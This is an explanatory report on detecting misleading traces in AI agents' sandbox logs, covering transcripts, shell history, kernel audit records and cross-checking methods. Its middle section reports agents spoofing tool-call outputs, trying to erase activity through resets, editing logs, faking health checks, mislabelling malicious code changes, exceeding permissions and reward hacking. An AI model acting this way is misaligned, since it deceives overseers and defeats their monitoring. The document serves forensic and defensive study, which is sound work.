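# Detecting misleading traces that AI agents leave in sandbox logs

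## What a sandbox records about an agent, and who can write to each record

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as a command shell, over many steps and with little human input. Developers often run its commands in a sandbox, an isolated container or virtual machine, to limit the damage that a mistake or an attack does to the computer outside. The shell may keep a list of commands, the operating system can record each program that starts, and the software around the model records the model's requests and the results. Investigators use these records to establish what an agent did, for instance after it has deleted a database or reported a test result that nobody can reproduce.

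Some of the traces are in files that the agent can edit. Intruders have long had reasons to tamper with the logs of machines they break into, and most methods for finding such tampering come from the older fields of intrusion detection and digital forensics. Agents add to the problem by producing more records than most people will read by eye. Khan and K S (2026), in *Soei*, counted 102,233 raw records and 20,577 tool executions in 45 sessions of coding agents, or about 2,270 records and 460 executions per session.

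### The path of one tool call

Suppose an agent repairing a program needs to install a missing software package. The model can only produce text, so it emits a tool call, a structured request that names a tool (here the shell) and a command. The harness is the software that passes the model's tool calls to the sandbox and returns the results. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) presents this cycle as a short algorithm. The harness starts a list of messages with the system's instructions and the user's request, sends the list to the model, and appends the model's output. If the output contains a tool call, the harness runs the tool, appends the result, and sends the longer list back to the model. The cycle ends when the model signals that it has finished or when the cycle reaches a step limit.

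The transcript is a saved copy of that exchange. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, lists its contents in *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* as the task instruction, the model's commentary and reasoning, its tool calls, and the tools' outputs. In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) studied how one agent stores all this on disk. They installed OpenClaw, a popular open-source assistant, in a virtual machine and compared disk images taken after each action to find which files had changed. Every tool call left two entries. The first holds the tool's name, its arguments and an identifier. The second repeats the identifier and adds the output, an error flag and a timestamp, sometimes with the command's exit code and duration. The record of the model's reasoning is less complete, because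 OpenClaw stores whatever the model's provider sends, and for current Claude and Gemini models that is a summary rather than the full text.

The harness passes the installation command to a shell, the program that interprets typed commands. Shells can keep a history of these commands, normally in a file in the user's home directory. In *Forensic Implications of Localized AI* (2026), a study of the traces that locally run language models leave, the shell history on Linux contained every command used to start the program llama.cpp, including any prompt on the same line. It contained none of the prompts typed after the program had started, because the shell was no longer reading the keyboard. Many harnesses also start a new, non-interactive shell for each command, and Bash, the most common shell on Linux, keeps no history in that mode by default. The package installation may therefore be missing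 from the shell history even if nobody deleted it.

To run the installer, the shell makes a system call, which is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. A process record is an entry that the operating system can log when a program starts, stops or makes a system call, for example to open a file or a network connection. *From Alerts to Intelligence* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists ETW on Windows, Linux Audit, and DTrace on FreeBSD as the usual tools for collecting process records. Process records are more detailed than transcripts. An installer typically starts other programs to download, unpack and compile files, and each can have its own process record, whereas the transcript has only the one command and whatever text the installer printed.

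If the download then passes through a proxy or firewall, that machine can keep a network log. According to *Data usage*, a page in Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent Claude Code, all outbound traffic from sessions in Anthropic's virtual machines goes through a proxy for audit logging. A session on a user's own computer has a comparable log only if the user or an employer has set one up.

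Two more records are kept further away. Telemetry consists of measurements and events that a machine sends to a monitoring system. Claude Code sends Anthropic figures on latency, reliability and patterns of use, without code or file paths, and users can switch this off. These figures might help confirm that a session took place, but not which package the agent installed. Platform logs are kept by the companies that run the model or the sandbox. *FALC* (2026), a research agenda for the forensics of AI systems, lists usage and billing records among them and notes that a host may also log requests and responses. Because the harness resends the accumulated messages to the model on each turn, a provider that logs requests holds a second copy of much of the transcript. Some platforms publish their logs. *AgentLogs* (2026) is a dataset with more than 28 million tool calls, taken from session logs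 that GitHub displays for agents working on public repositories.

### Who can change what

A recording point is the place where something observes an event and writes it down, such as the shell, the kernel, the harness or the network. For the transcript, the main question is whether the harness runs inside or outside the sandbox.

Inspect, UK AISI's harness for testing models, normally runs outside the sandbox. UK AISI's *Sandboxing* explains that the main evaluation process handles the model's tool calls, while the shell commands inside them run in an isolated environment. This separation depends on a setting described in UK AISI's *Sandboxes*. The "docker" option runs commands in a container, while the "local" option runs them in the same file system as the evaluation. UK AISI recommends "local" only if the whole evaluation already sits inside another sandbox. OpenClaw's *Sandboxing* describes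 a similar choice, in which the harness stays on the host computer and the tools run in a sandbox if the user has enabled one, or on the host otherwise. Strands Agents' *Sandbox*, which covers another agent framework, distinguishes between sandboxing the entire agent and sandboxing only its operations.

When the harness and the agent's commands run on the same machine under the same user account, the agent's tools can access the transcript like any other file. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang et al., 2026) compares three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, with the protections of an ordinary operating system. In an operating system, the kernel writes the audit trail, and the audited program cannot change it. The coding agents write their own transcripts, to files that their tools can modify. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code says that transcripts are stored as plain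 text and that file permissions are their only protection. Those permissions keep other user accounts out of a transcript, but they don't stop an agent that runs under the account that owns it.

Pirch and colleagues found a similar problem in the OpenClaw family of assistants. Operating systems protect their logs with strict permissions, append-only files and access rules that users cannot override, but most of these assistants keep a simple log file that a malicious tool or add-on can overwrite.

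The table gives the usual arrangement for each record, assuming that code inside the sandbox cannot break out to the host.

| Record | Who writes it | Where it is stored | Can sandbox code change stored entries with ordinary rights? | With administrator rights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript, harness inside the sandbox | Harness | Usually a file in the user's home directory | Yes, if harness and commands share an account | Yes |
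| Transcript, harness outside the sandbox | Harness | Host computer or a server | No | No |
| Shell history | Shell | A file in the user's home directory | Yes | Yes |
| Process record, stored in the sandbox | Kernel and its audit tool | Protected system log | Normally no | Yes |
| Process record, stored outside | Host kernel, or an audit tool that forwards its entries | Host computer or a server | No | No |
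| Telemetry | A program on the monitored machine | The monitoring system's server | No, though it may affect what the program sends later | No, and it can affect later entries more easily |
| Network log | Proxy or firewall | The proxy or firewall, or a log server | No | No |
| Platform log | Model provider or hosting platform | The company's servers | No | No |

An entry with a "no" in the last two columns is protected only after it arrives, so it can still be false. A harness outside the sandbox copies the text returned from inside, and if a program in the sandbox returns false output, the harness accurately copies that output into the transcript. Even the best-protected transcript can therefore contain a spoofed tool call, which is one whose recorded command or result differs from what the sandbox executed.

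Who can write to the process records depends on whether the sandbox is a container or a virtual machine. Containers share their host's kernel, so the host can record what runs in them and store the entries where the containers can't access them. A virtual machine has its own kernel, and an administrator inside it controls that kernel's logging.

Designers have done little to protect the weaker rows. *Auditable Agents* (2026) surveyed existing approaches to holding agents accountable and found only two with any records that reveal tampering. The cybersecurity center at NIST, the American standards agency, calls for logs that resist tampering by the agent systems themselves, according to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026). Sealing a log, which a later section explains, does not make up for recording events from the wrong place. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026)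 cites an experiment in which a sealed log that a harness kept about itself exposed none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside the harness exposed all 28.

### Five kinds of misleading artifact

A misleading artifact is a trace, or a gap where a trace should be, that gives a false picture of what happened, whether or not anyone intended it. The usual way to sort such artifacts comes from research on anti-forensics, the obstruction of digital investigations. Harris (2006) set out to give that field a common definition and a set of categories. *SoK* (Schneider, Ramming and colleagues, 2026), a review of 123 publications on anti-forensics, describes two earlier definitions that Harris criticized. One covered attempts to limit the finding, collection and validation of electronic data, and Harris objected that it left out the analysis of evidence. The other referred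 to reducing the quantity and quality of evidence, and in Harris's view ignored the forensic process. Harris defined anti-forensics as any attempt to make evidence less available or less useful to that process, and divided it into four classes, each of which also occurs innocently.

Claude Code deletes most transcripts after 30 days unless the user changes the setting, according to Anthropic. An investigator who arrives in the sixth week may therefore find no transcript even if nobody tampered with the records.

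Evidence can be hidden, meaning it exists where the investigator does not look. Gruber and Hilgert found that when a user deletes a session in OpenClaw, the software renames the transcript and removes it from the session index. An investigator who checks only the index will miss the transcript, which is still on the disk.

A third class is evidence that is never created because something has removed its source. For example, Claude Code sends no telemetry to Anthropic by default when a customer uses the model through certain other cloud companies. An analyst who expects telemetry from every machine could mistake its absence for sabotage.

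Counterfeit evidence shows an event that did not happen or attributes a real event to the wrong source. When OpenClaw's main agent delegates work to a subagent, the subagent's transcript labels the main agent's instructions as coming from the user. Gruber and Hilgert advise investigators to trace such entries back to the parent session before blaming a person.

Flooding a log with irrelevant entries should be treated as a separate class. Garfinkel's *Anti-Forensics* (2007) used the word "chaff" for material that wastes an examiner's time and hides information. Flooding overlaps with hiding but needs a different remedy, because the investigator already has the right file and lacks only the time to read it. Normal activity alone is enough to cause the problem. Analysts often turn process records into a provenance graph, which shows which processes read, wrote or started what. Sun and colleagues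 report that in one graph from DARPA, the American defence research agency, fewer than 50 of more than 800,000 nodes belong to the simulated attacks.

It is hard to tell from the older literature how common each class is among agents. In a review of 123 papers by Schneider and colleagues, falsifying or manipulating data was the most studied technique (42 papers), ahead of hiding (29) and wiping traces (19). These counts measure researchers' interests up to July 2024. About half of the papers concern data storage, and the review has no category for agents.

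Nobody meant to deceive anyone in the five examples above, so some writers would not count them as anti-forensics. Sremack and Antonov's 2007 definition, which Schneider and colleagues discuss with approval, requires that the activity intentionally aim to deceive or impede the analysis. That requirement suits a court, which has to assign blame, but it is hard to apply with only a log, which can show that an entry is missing long before there is evidence of why. It therefore makes sense to establish first that the log is misleading and ask about intent afterwards.

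### Accidents that look like tampering

Resets are perhaps the most obvious cause of innocent gaps. GitHub runs each session of its cloud agents in a fresh sandbox, according to *AgentLogs*, so anything the previous session left only in its own file system is missing from the next one. On a user's own machine, a restart may clear the temporary files in which Claude Code keeps drafts and helper scripts.

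Logging software can also crash, and repairing the damaged log can leave a misleading record. UK AISI's *inspect log* describes a command for recovering Inspect logs, with two ways to treat test cases that were still running at the time of the crash. By default, the command marks them as cancelled. The alternative setting records them as terminated by the operator, and the recovered log can then end with the status "success". A reader who did not know about the recovery would naturally assume that somebody had stopped the run on purpose.

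Entries can disappear without any crash. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) measures how many records are lost when several writers add to an agent's audit ledger at the same time. The ledger lost 9.66% of records without warning with two writers, and 31.32% with eight. The software that read the ledger also skipped malformed lines silently unless it counted them separately. Ordinary bugs can remove entries too. UK AISI reports fixing a bug in Inspect that dropped sandbox events from other tasks while one task was suppressing its own.

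Process records are better protected but can still be incomplete. Pirch and colleagues warn that a kernel monitor attached to a single process may miss the other processes it starts. Containers complicate this because the background service of Docker, a common container system, starts their programs under a different parent process. Pirch and colleagues extended their monitor to follow both child processes and container programs. In the DARPA data, Sun and colleagues found that important processes had no names and that some of the attackers' commands were missing, because of poor capture on the FreeBSD machine. In a real investigation, it would have looked very much as if the intruder had removed the missing commands.

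Harnesses often cut long output before returning it to the model. The model then does not receive any error message beyond the cut, and the transcript may lack it too. As a result, the model may write in its notes that an installation succeeded when it failed. Agents also make mistakes when they have complete information. A false note in a progress file looks the same whether the model erred or deceived, and its recorded reasoning does not settle which happened, since the summaries that providers release are not necessarily faithful to the underlying reasoning, as Gruber and Hilgert caution.

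The same two researchers gave OpenClaw identical requests under conditions as constant as they could make them, and it still left different traces, a difficulty that older software rarely posed. A request for a reminder sometimes produced a scheduled job and sometimes an edit to a file of standing tasks. An investigator therefore cannot conclude that someone removed a trace merely because an earlier run of the same task left one.

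Context can help distinguish deliberate falsification from an accident. *Reconstructing Digital Evidence* (2011), a textbook chapter, warns that a single piece of digital evidence may have several interpretations. Most of the accidents above affect entries regardless of their content: a retention rule deletes by age, a reset deletes everything, and the losses from a crash start at a particular moment. A gap around one consequential command in an otherwise continuous log is therefore harder to explain as an accident than a gap that matches a known restart, although a lost write could still cause it. Gruber and Hilgert write that a tool call that appears in OpenClaw's runtime log but not in the session transcript can suggest tampering. OpenClaw deletes the runtime log after 24 hours, so an investigator must secure a copy before then to make this comparison. Even a proven edit doesn't show who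 made it, because the user and other programs may have had access to the same file.

### Detectors that assume an intact log

Much intrusion detection research does not address any of this. A host-based intrusion detection system checks a machine's process records for signs of an attack. Sun and colleagues built one called SHIELD, in which a small model picks out suspicious periods and a large language model investigates them. On the DARPA data, SHIELD's precision (the share of its alerts that were correct) averaged 0.98, while the best earlier system they tested reached 0.32.

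The researchers state that these results assume nobody has tampered with the logs from the host's auditing tools. They say they follow five earlier systems in this (AirTag, NodLink, ORTHRUS, Flash and MAGIC), concede that advanced attackers might be able to break the assumption, and refer to tamper-evident logging as a defence. They also tested SHIELD against mimicry, in which an attacker imitates normal behavior, and report that it held up. But mimicry adds misleading events to a log that still accurately records what happened, so the precision figures don't show how well SHIELD or its rivals would perform if entries were missing or false.

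The assumption is reasonable for process records, because the kernel makes the entries, an intruder with ordinary rights normally cannot alter them, and other researchers work on protecting the files. It fits poorly with monitors that read an agent's transcript. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes logging at eight stages of an application's work, from the user's prompt to the final response, and includes tampering with telemetry among the threats to watch for. Where the harness shares an account with the agent's tools, a monitor that depends on the local transcript is more exposed than SHIELD, because changing that file takes no administrator rights.

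## What AI agents have done to their own records

The best-documented case of agents tampering with their own transcripts dates from July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI gave three outside researchers about 1,300 transcripts from the incident, including the agents' full reasoning, and let them work at its offices for six days. Two of the researchers came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports their findings. The researchers took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models and could redact non-public information.

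### Why the agents tampered

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model must turn a known flaw in a program into a working attack. To prove success, an agent submits a flag, a piece of data that the program protects. From July 7, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on these tasks, and each agent was supposed to work alone. Some of the tasks are probably impossible. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says that no model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks.

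Agents that were stuck looked for other ways to pass. They found they could leave one another messages in a software repository their sandboxes shared, and by July 13 about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, most of them trying to learn how ExploitGym's scorer worked. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

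Within hours of the first message, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without attacking the programs. As METR understands it, they could have submitted these flags and passed. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that an automated grader would read each transcript and reject any flag obtained in an unintended way. OpenAI had not set up such a grader, but the agents believed it existed and tried to fool it. They called an agent "poisoned" if its transcript already showed the flag.

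METR infers this motive from the agents' recorded reasoning. In the cases it saw, agents that reasoned about manipulating their transcripts always had the automated grader in mind, not people. A separate search for reasoning about avoiding human detection found only rare and weak examples, and OpenAI likewise reports little evidence of attempts to thwart human reviewers. The agents also showed no interest in disguising their reasoning, where they discussed cheating openly. An agent that expected a person to read the whole transcript would have had good reason to disguise that reasoning.

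The stated motive is therefore fairly credible, with some reservations. The researchers relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the transcripts, and they cannot rule out that it misled them about agents much like itself. METR's search found between three and six agents that considered reporting the hacking to a human or anyone else outside, and none did. Agents also often reasoned about evading automated security checks, for example by faking the health checks that OpenAI's systems use to see whether a machine is working. In any case, a false output written for a grader is just as misleading to a person who reads the same transcript.

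### Spoofed tool calls and edited files

METR ran a classifier over the transcripts and found that at least 20% of the agents showed clear interest in tampering. METR thinks this is an underestimate. Earlier counts came to around 50%, but they used looser criteria and included some other kinds of tampering with the scorer.

Far fewer agents succeeded. At least 96 transcripts, a little over 7%, contained spoofed tool calls, and the ones that METR found were small tests. In one, a command should have printed "REAL" and then paused, but the recorded output is "SPOOFTEST", and it came back immediately. A reader can catch this without a second record because the output contradicts the command. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood member of the team, writes in a short summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, that all the spoofs they saw were easy to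 notice. The agents also had to prepare each spoof, and those preparations remained visible in their transcripts.

The forgeries became harder to spot during the week. In the widely shared version of July 9, the real output still appeared in the transcript beside the false text. From July 11, some agents could suppress the real output, and a few hours later some could make the transcript show a different command from the one that ran. METR found no transcript in which an agent used this on a large scale or to fake a result that mattered.

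Subtler forgeries may have escaped the search. METR knows that its classifier missed some cases, including one by the agent that founded the message board, and expects the true share to be somewhat above 7%. However, it argues that crude tests are far from a forgery that removes all evidence of itself, so if agents had got that far, the transcripts should also contain some attempts of intermediate quality. This argument is reasonable for agents that developed their methods together and posted the results where the investigators could read them, but it would be much weaker for an agent that worked alone and had no reason to announce its tests.

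The 7% also does not estimate how often agents tamper in general, because OpenAI selected most of the transcripts by searching for references to the message board where agents were sharing the spoofing tools. At least a dozen agents helped to develop the methods, and nearly a hundred copied them. One agent that coordinated much of the work on the board devoted more than 15% of its assignments to manipulating transcripts. Most of the 96 cases therefore reflect the spread of a shared method, and agents that could not communicate might have produced far fewer. At least three agents do seem to have spoofed tool calls before the shared method appeared, although METR warns that its reconstructed timestamps may be wrong.

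Tampering was risky for the agents, and failures left their own traces. One transcript ends about 22 seconds after its agent first spoofed a tool call, probably because the agent had crashed its container or disabled the service that ran its tools. On the evening of July 9, seven agents stopped within five minutes, more than in any other five-minute interval in the surrounding 16 hours. Another agent then warned the board to stop a particular experiment. METR did not have time to confirm that the experiment was the cause.

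Agents also commonly edited log files inside their containers. This did not affect the transcripts that METR read, because a different mechanism recorded those. The agents usually realized that a grader was unlikely to use the files they could edit, but some edited them anyway. One that had just exposed its flag reasoned, "External scorer likely still sees raw, but perhaps deletion helps." If OpenAI had kept only the files in the containers, investigators would have read the edited versions.

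### Missing entries

METR found no case up to July 13 in which an agent changed or removed an existing entry in its transcript. This is harder to establish than the presence of a spoof, because containers sometimes reset, which removed the agent's recent activity from its transcript. The agents never worked out why these resets happened, but some tried to cause one to erase their activity. METR saw no sign that any of them succeeded, and the board records a long series of failures. However, a successful attempt could have removed the evidence of itself.

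To estimate how much was missing, the researchers picked 100 random messages from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that produced each one. They concluded that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Most transcripts were missing a small part of what the agent did, at least partly because of resets, and some were cut off early, so gaps were much more common than known forgeries.

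OpenAI's staff removed some records too. On July 6, while responding to an earlier break-in by agents, they replaced the software repository with a fresh copy, which cleared all the messages agents had left there. OpenAI reports it preserved the old system's storage, so those messages may still exist. METR saw only one transcript from before the replacement.

The finding about retroactive edits does not extend past July 13. Agents compromised more of OpenAI's infrastructure over the following six days, and METR had no transcripts from that period, so it cannot rule out that they gained the ability to change earlier records. By the time OpenAI copied the message board on July 20, agents had gained administrator rights over the computers that hosted it. METR still thinks it unlikely that agents materially altered the board, since they had little reason to delete their messages and every earlier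 attempt it saw had failed.

### Did the tampering reach OpenAI's graders and monitors?

METR writes that agents altered outputs in the transcripts it received. OpenAI acknowledges that its models sometimes tried to erase or tamper with their outputs and message logs, but adds that no attempt it observed "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". These statements seem to contradict each other.

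METR's claim covers the content of about 1,300 transcripts from one week, some of which contain spoofed tool calls. OpenAI's claim covers the attempts it observed while reviewing the incident and earlier training, and the logs that reach its graders and monitors. OpenAI does not specify which logs these are or what would count as affecting them.

Both claims can be true if "affected" means that an agent changed or deleted stored entries. A spoofed tool call does neither, since the entry is false from the start. METR also found no successful edit of a stored entry, so on this reading it agrees with OpenAI. But people who rely on the monitors could still be misled, because an unaltered log can contain a record of something that never happened.

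The claims are also compatible if the graders and monitors use a separate log that the spoofing did not change, but neither organization describes one. METR guesses instead that a grader checking for cheating would have read the same kind of transcript that METR received. If the monitors read those transcripts too, and if "affected" includes false content, then OpenAI's statement is wrong about at least some of the 96 cases. The statement could be true of the graders in this test because none of them read transcripts.

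The narrow meaning, that no agent changed stored entries, seems the most likely. OpenAI's comments on METR's text before publication led to corrections, but the finding about altered outputs remained. METR did not see OpenAI's report in advance or try to confirm it. *Rogue OpenAI agents covered up tracks after hacking government websites, report says* (2026), an AFP story in The Straits Times, mentions that OpenAI's models had tried unsuccessfully to erase or modify their activity logs. This fairly describes the attempts to change stored entries but omits the spoofed outputs that did end up in transcripts.

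### Concealed activity on the public web

The AFP story was mainly about a different investigation, *Rogue Agents Investigation* (Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues, 2026), which examined how OpenAI agents had behaved on public websites between March and September 2026. The investigators work for Asymmetric Security, a digital forensics company, and spent 48 hours on the project using only public data. The agents seem to have started with ordinary research tasks, such as looking up Australian health statistics. When they had trouble retrieving the data, they used outside web services to get around the limits of their sandboxes. Some of these tactics left records "erased or inaccessible", so the investigators could not rule out that the agents had obtained sensitive data.

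According to The Straits Times, the agents opened private accounts with a web service, which concealed their searches, and created temporary email inboxes, one of which would delete itself after 48 hours. The newspaper's headline describes the agents as covering up their tracks, and the article begins with an attempt to erase traces. Asymmetric was more cautious and could not determine whether the concealment was deliberate. Pippa Thompson, one of its founders, told the *Financial Times* only that this was possible, according to Smalley (2026) in *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites*. Smalley adds that no outside experts had yet confirmed the findings. OpenAI responded that most of the activity it had reviewed so far was routine research.

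Both practices could be innocent. Many websites require an email address to register, and a temporary inbox is a quick way to get one. The service deletes the inbox automatically, regardless of the agent's intent. Private accounts can offer features that public ones lack. For the July incident, METR could look for a motive in the agents' reasoning, but Asymmetric had only the traces left on other people's websites. If OpenAI still has the transcripts of these agents, they are the obvious place to look for a motive.

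Majid and colleagues reproduce a message that an agent appears to have posted on a public wiki on June 21, requesting Australian prescription data. An administrator of the wiki later deleted the page, and the message is known only because another site had preserved a copy. An investigator who didn't know that an administrator had deleted the page might have blamed the agent.

### False accounts of work

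Agents have also left the logs unaltered but misdescribed their work elsewhere. During the attack on Hugging Face, one agent submitted a malicious change to a private code repository and described it as temporary network diagnostics. Another added a malicious configuration file with a note calling it a "standalone metadata test". METR counts these among the strongest examples it found of agents trying to avoid detection by people. A reviewer could have discovered the deception by reading the changes, which the repository stored beside the descriptions. OpenAI reports that nobody merged the first change into Hugging Face's code.

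OpenAI's review of earlier training found a case where the submitted work was itself misleading. An agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, using only a tool that showed how the library responded to test inputs. The agent found a way to read the original and submitted an exact copy. The training process rewarded it as if it had done the work, and OpenAI says this reinforced the behavior. Someone who looked only at the submission and its score would have concluded that the agent was very good at reconstructing software.

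Sometimes the instructions call for a false record. In another training task, an agent had to edit a post on a practice social media site so that its "updated" time read noon on April 22, 2025. The site offered no way to set the time, so the agent obtained administrator rights and changed it. OpenAI rightly objects that the agent exceeded its permissions, but the task had asked for the false time. An investigator who found the false time but hadn't seen the instructions might well have assumed that the agent wanted to hide when it had made the edit.

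Other false accounts are probably mistakes. In messages on their board, agents treated it as fact that the scorer checked how they had obtained their flags. OpenAI never ran such a check, so anyone who reconstructed the test from those messages alone would have described it incorrectly. Several agents also announced that the container resets followed a regular schedule, but the resets they predicted did not arrive on time. The investigators' own agents made similar errors. One made up a number of differences that it reported between two sets of data. METR attributed this to poor reliability and judgment. It did not notice any specific case in which the model had lied, but it was not confident that it would have caught one.

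## Checking shell histories and process records against each other

METR's investigators could recognize the crude spoofed tool calls of July 2026 from the transcript alone. A forgery that fits its surroundings is harder to notice, and a deleted line may leave nothing to read. Finding these takes a second record of the same events, made at a different recording point. Checking the two records for differences is called cross-view comparison. In a Linux sandbox, investigators can compare a record that the agent can edit, such as the shell history, with a process record that the kernel makes.

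### What Bash keeps in its history

Bash keeps the list of commands in memory and copies the latest ones (500 by default) to the history file only when it exits, according to *Bash History Facilities*, a chapter of GNU's manual for the shell. Depending on a setting, it either appends them to the file or overwrites what the file held, and overwriting can erase another session's commands. If Bash cannot write to the file, perhaps because the container has a read-only file system, it saves nothing.

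The commands are also lost if the shell is killed before it saves them, which happens easily in a sandbox. According to GNU's *Interactive Shell Behavior*, an interactive Bash shell normally ignores SIGTERM, the signal that requests that a program stop. Docker stops a container by sending SIGTERM to its main program and, after ten seconds by default, killing whatever is still running. A shell still open then loses its unsaved commands, which leaves an unintended gap in the history.

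Even the entries that Bash saves contain little detail. They include times only if the user has turned on timestamps. They record each command before Bash replaces variables with their values, so a line that deletes `$OUT` does not show which directory was deleted. A script appears only as the line that started it. Depending on its settings, Bash can also skip certain commands, such as immediate repeats, and some Linux systems turn on such filters for new users. The history may even contain a command that nobody ran. If a user recalls an earlier line, edits it and then moves away without pressing Enter, Bash can keep the edited version.

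Agents often leave no shell history to examine, because many harnesses pass each command to a new, non-interactive shell. GNU's *What is an Interactive Shell?* defines an interactive shell, roughly, as one that reads from and writes to a terminal and was started without a command string. UK AISI's *Standard Tools* describes two tools in Inspect, an ordinary Bash tool that runs each call in a new shell and a session tool that keeps one shell open between calls. The shell that OpenAI hosts for its customers' agents does not support interactive terminal sessions.

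The strength of an empty history as evidence of tampering therefore depends on how often untouched sessions leave one. Suppose, with invented figures, that 98% of untouched harness sessions end with an empty history, and that every session whose history was wiped does too. Finding an empty file then multiplies the odds of tampering by only 1/0.98, or about 1.02. If an administrator works in an interactive shell, perhaps only 2% of untouched sessions leave an empty file, and the same finding multiplies the odds by 50. In a sandbox whose harness uses fresh shells, a history file with entries is more surprising than an empty one. Somebody may have opened an interactive shell, a program may have written to the file, or the file may have been left in the container image when it was built.

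### What audit entries, process accounting and memory add

Linux Audit can fill many of these gaps, but it logs only the events its rules specify. The most useful rule covers execve, the system call that starts a new program in a process. Each start produces a group of entries that share a timestamp and serial number. Together they give the process ID, the parent process ID, the user account, the program's path, and its arguments after Bash has expanded any variables. For example, they show the directory name where the history shows only `$OUT`. Other rules can cover changes to particular files, including the history file.

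Audit entries also have a field for the account that originally logged in, which stays the same if the person later switches to an administrator account. This field is less useful for agents because programs that a container service starts usually have no login, which leaves it unset. Investigators then have to identify the agent's programs by their container or by tracing their parent processes.

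One command can start many programs or none. Bash runs some commands itself, such as `cd`, and these produce no execve entry. But when a harness passes a command string to a new shell, the shell's arguments contain the whole string, including any built-in commands, so an investigator can compare the audit entry with the transcript almost word for word. This doesn't work in a persistent session, because the shell starts once and receives later commands as input.

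Process accounting is an older and simpler Linux facility. When a process ends, the kernel adds a short entry with the program's name (cut to 15 characters), user, start time, processor time and exit status. The entry leaves out the program's arguments, so it does not show, for example, which files a program deleted. A program still running when the machine crashes gets no entry. Processor time and exit status are still good checks on a claimed result. Suppose a transcript shows a processor-intensive test run that took 20 minutes and passed, but the matching accounting entry has 0.2 seconds of processor time and a failure status. Unless the work ran in child processes, which have their own entries, the transcript is probably wrong.

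Examiners can sometimes recover commands from memory as well, because Bash holds its history list there until it exits. A copy of the machine's memory made during the session may contain commands that never reached the file. Volatility, an open-source tool for analyzing such copies, searches the memory of each Bash process for the text of a timestamp, finds the history entry that refers to it, and reads the command from there. Bash gives entries a time in memory even if the user has not set it to save times in the file. The times on the oldest entries can be wrong, though, because commands that Bash loaded from a file without timestamps all receive the time of loading. A month of old work can therefore look like a burst of activity at the start of the session.

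This works best for a long-lived shell. A shell started to run one command may exist for less than a second, and the kernel can reuse its memory soon after it exits. Fragments may survive, but often without enough context to show which process they came from or when. Memory also contains the arguments of a running process, but some ordinary server programs overwrite theirs to display a status message, so the audit entry from when the program started is better evidence of the original arguments.

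### MITRE's guidance on missing history

MITRE, an American nonprofit research organization, maintains ATT&CK, a public catalog of attackers' techniques with advice on detecting them. The current version, v20, came out on October 13, 2026 (MITRE, *Updates*, 2026). MITRE's *Behavioral Detection of Command History Clearing* (2025) uses audit entries for program starts and file deletions to detect cleared histories on Linux. Analysts choose which history files to watch and how soon after a login or command a deletion looks suspicious. MITRE suggests that an administrator's session with no history may deserve more suspicion than an ordinary user's.

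To detect impaired logging, MITRE's *Prevent Command History Logging* (2026) recommends looking for a change to the settings that control history, combined with a lack of expected history writes while a shell is active. Requiring both signs makes sense because people also change these settings for convenience, and shells fail to save history for all the reasons above. With an agent, however, history writes are missing almost all the time. A harness that starts a fresh shell for every command produces constant activity but no history, because those shells were never expected to write any. An operator who applied the rule unchanged would in effect be relying on the settings change alone.

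MITRE's *Detection Strategy for Impair Defenses via Impair Command History Logging* (2025) has a field for the accounts that must always have a command history. To adapt the rule for agents, operators could leave the agent's account off that list or apply the rule only to interactive shells. None of these entries gives a detection rate or a false-alarm rate, so there is no published basis for judging how well the rules work on people, let alone agents.

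Rules that look only at program starts also miss whatever a shell does internally. MITRE notes that its older Windows rule, *Clear Powershell Console Command History* (2020), does not detect clearing within the console, and rates the rule's coverage of the technique as low. Bash's built-in commands create the same gap on Linux, which is a good reason to record changes to the history file as well as program starts.

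To prevent tampering with shell history, MITRE's *Indicator Removal* (2020) recommends sending the history to a remote store, making its settings read-only and restricting who can delete the history file. Remote storage seems the most valuable of these for a sandbox, but if Bash writes the file only on exit, forwarding it won't capture commands from a session that is still open.

### Comparing the records step by step

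A full comparison can also reveal invented and altered entries, which these alerts miss. Let I be the list of events in the record that the agent could edit (a shell history or a transcript), and let O be the list of events in the process record. The aim is to pair as many events in I with events in O as possible, then explain any left unpaired.

1. Normalize both records. Put all times in one format and time zone, and translate process numbers, since a program in a container has one number inside it and another on the host. Write file paths in full, fill in the values of variables where they are known, and split lines that contain several commands.
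2. Match the events. Pair an entry in I with an entry in O when the process, parent and arguments agree and the times differ by less than a chosen margin. Bash's history has no process numbers, so matches there depend on arguments, order, time and whether the program's parent was the agent's shell. Start with strict criteria and relax them for entries still without a partner.
3. Remove differences with a known innocent cause, such as built-in commands, mistyped commands, programs that other programs started, and periods in which the audit system lost entries. Write down the reason for each removal.
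4. Examine the rest, using other evidence such as saved files, network logs and the shell's settings.

A program that appears only in the process records suggests that somebody deleted its command from the shell history or that the command was never recorded there. The program's parent process helps to tell which. A program started by a scheduled job isn't expected to have a line in the shell history, but one started directly by the agent's interactive shell normally does.

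A command that appears in the shell history but not in the process record may have been fabricated. Before concluding that, an investigator needs to know that the command would have started a program and that the process record was working at the time. If the audit system was dropping entries, a missing entry is very weak evidence of fabrication.

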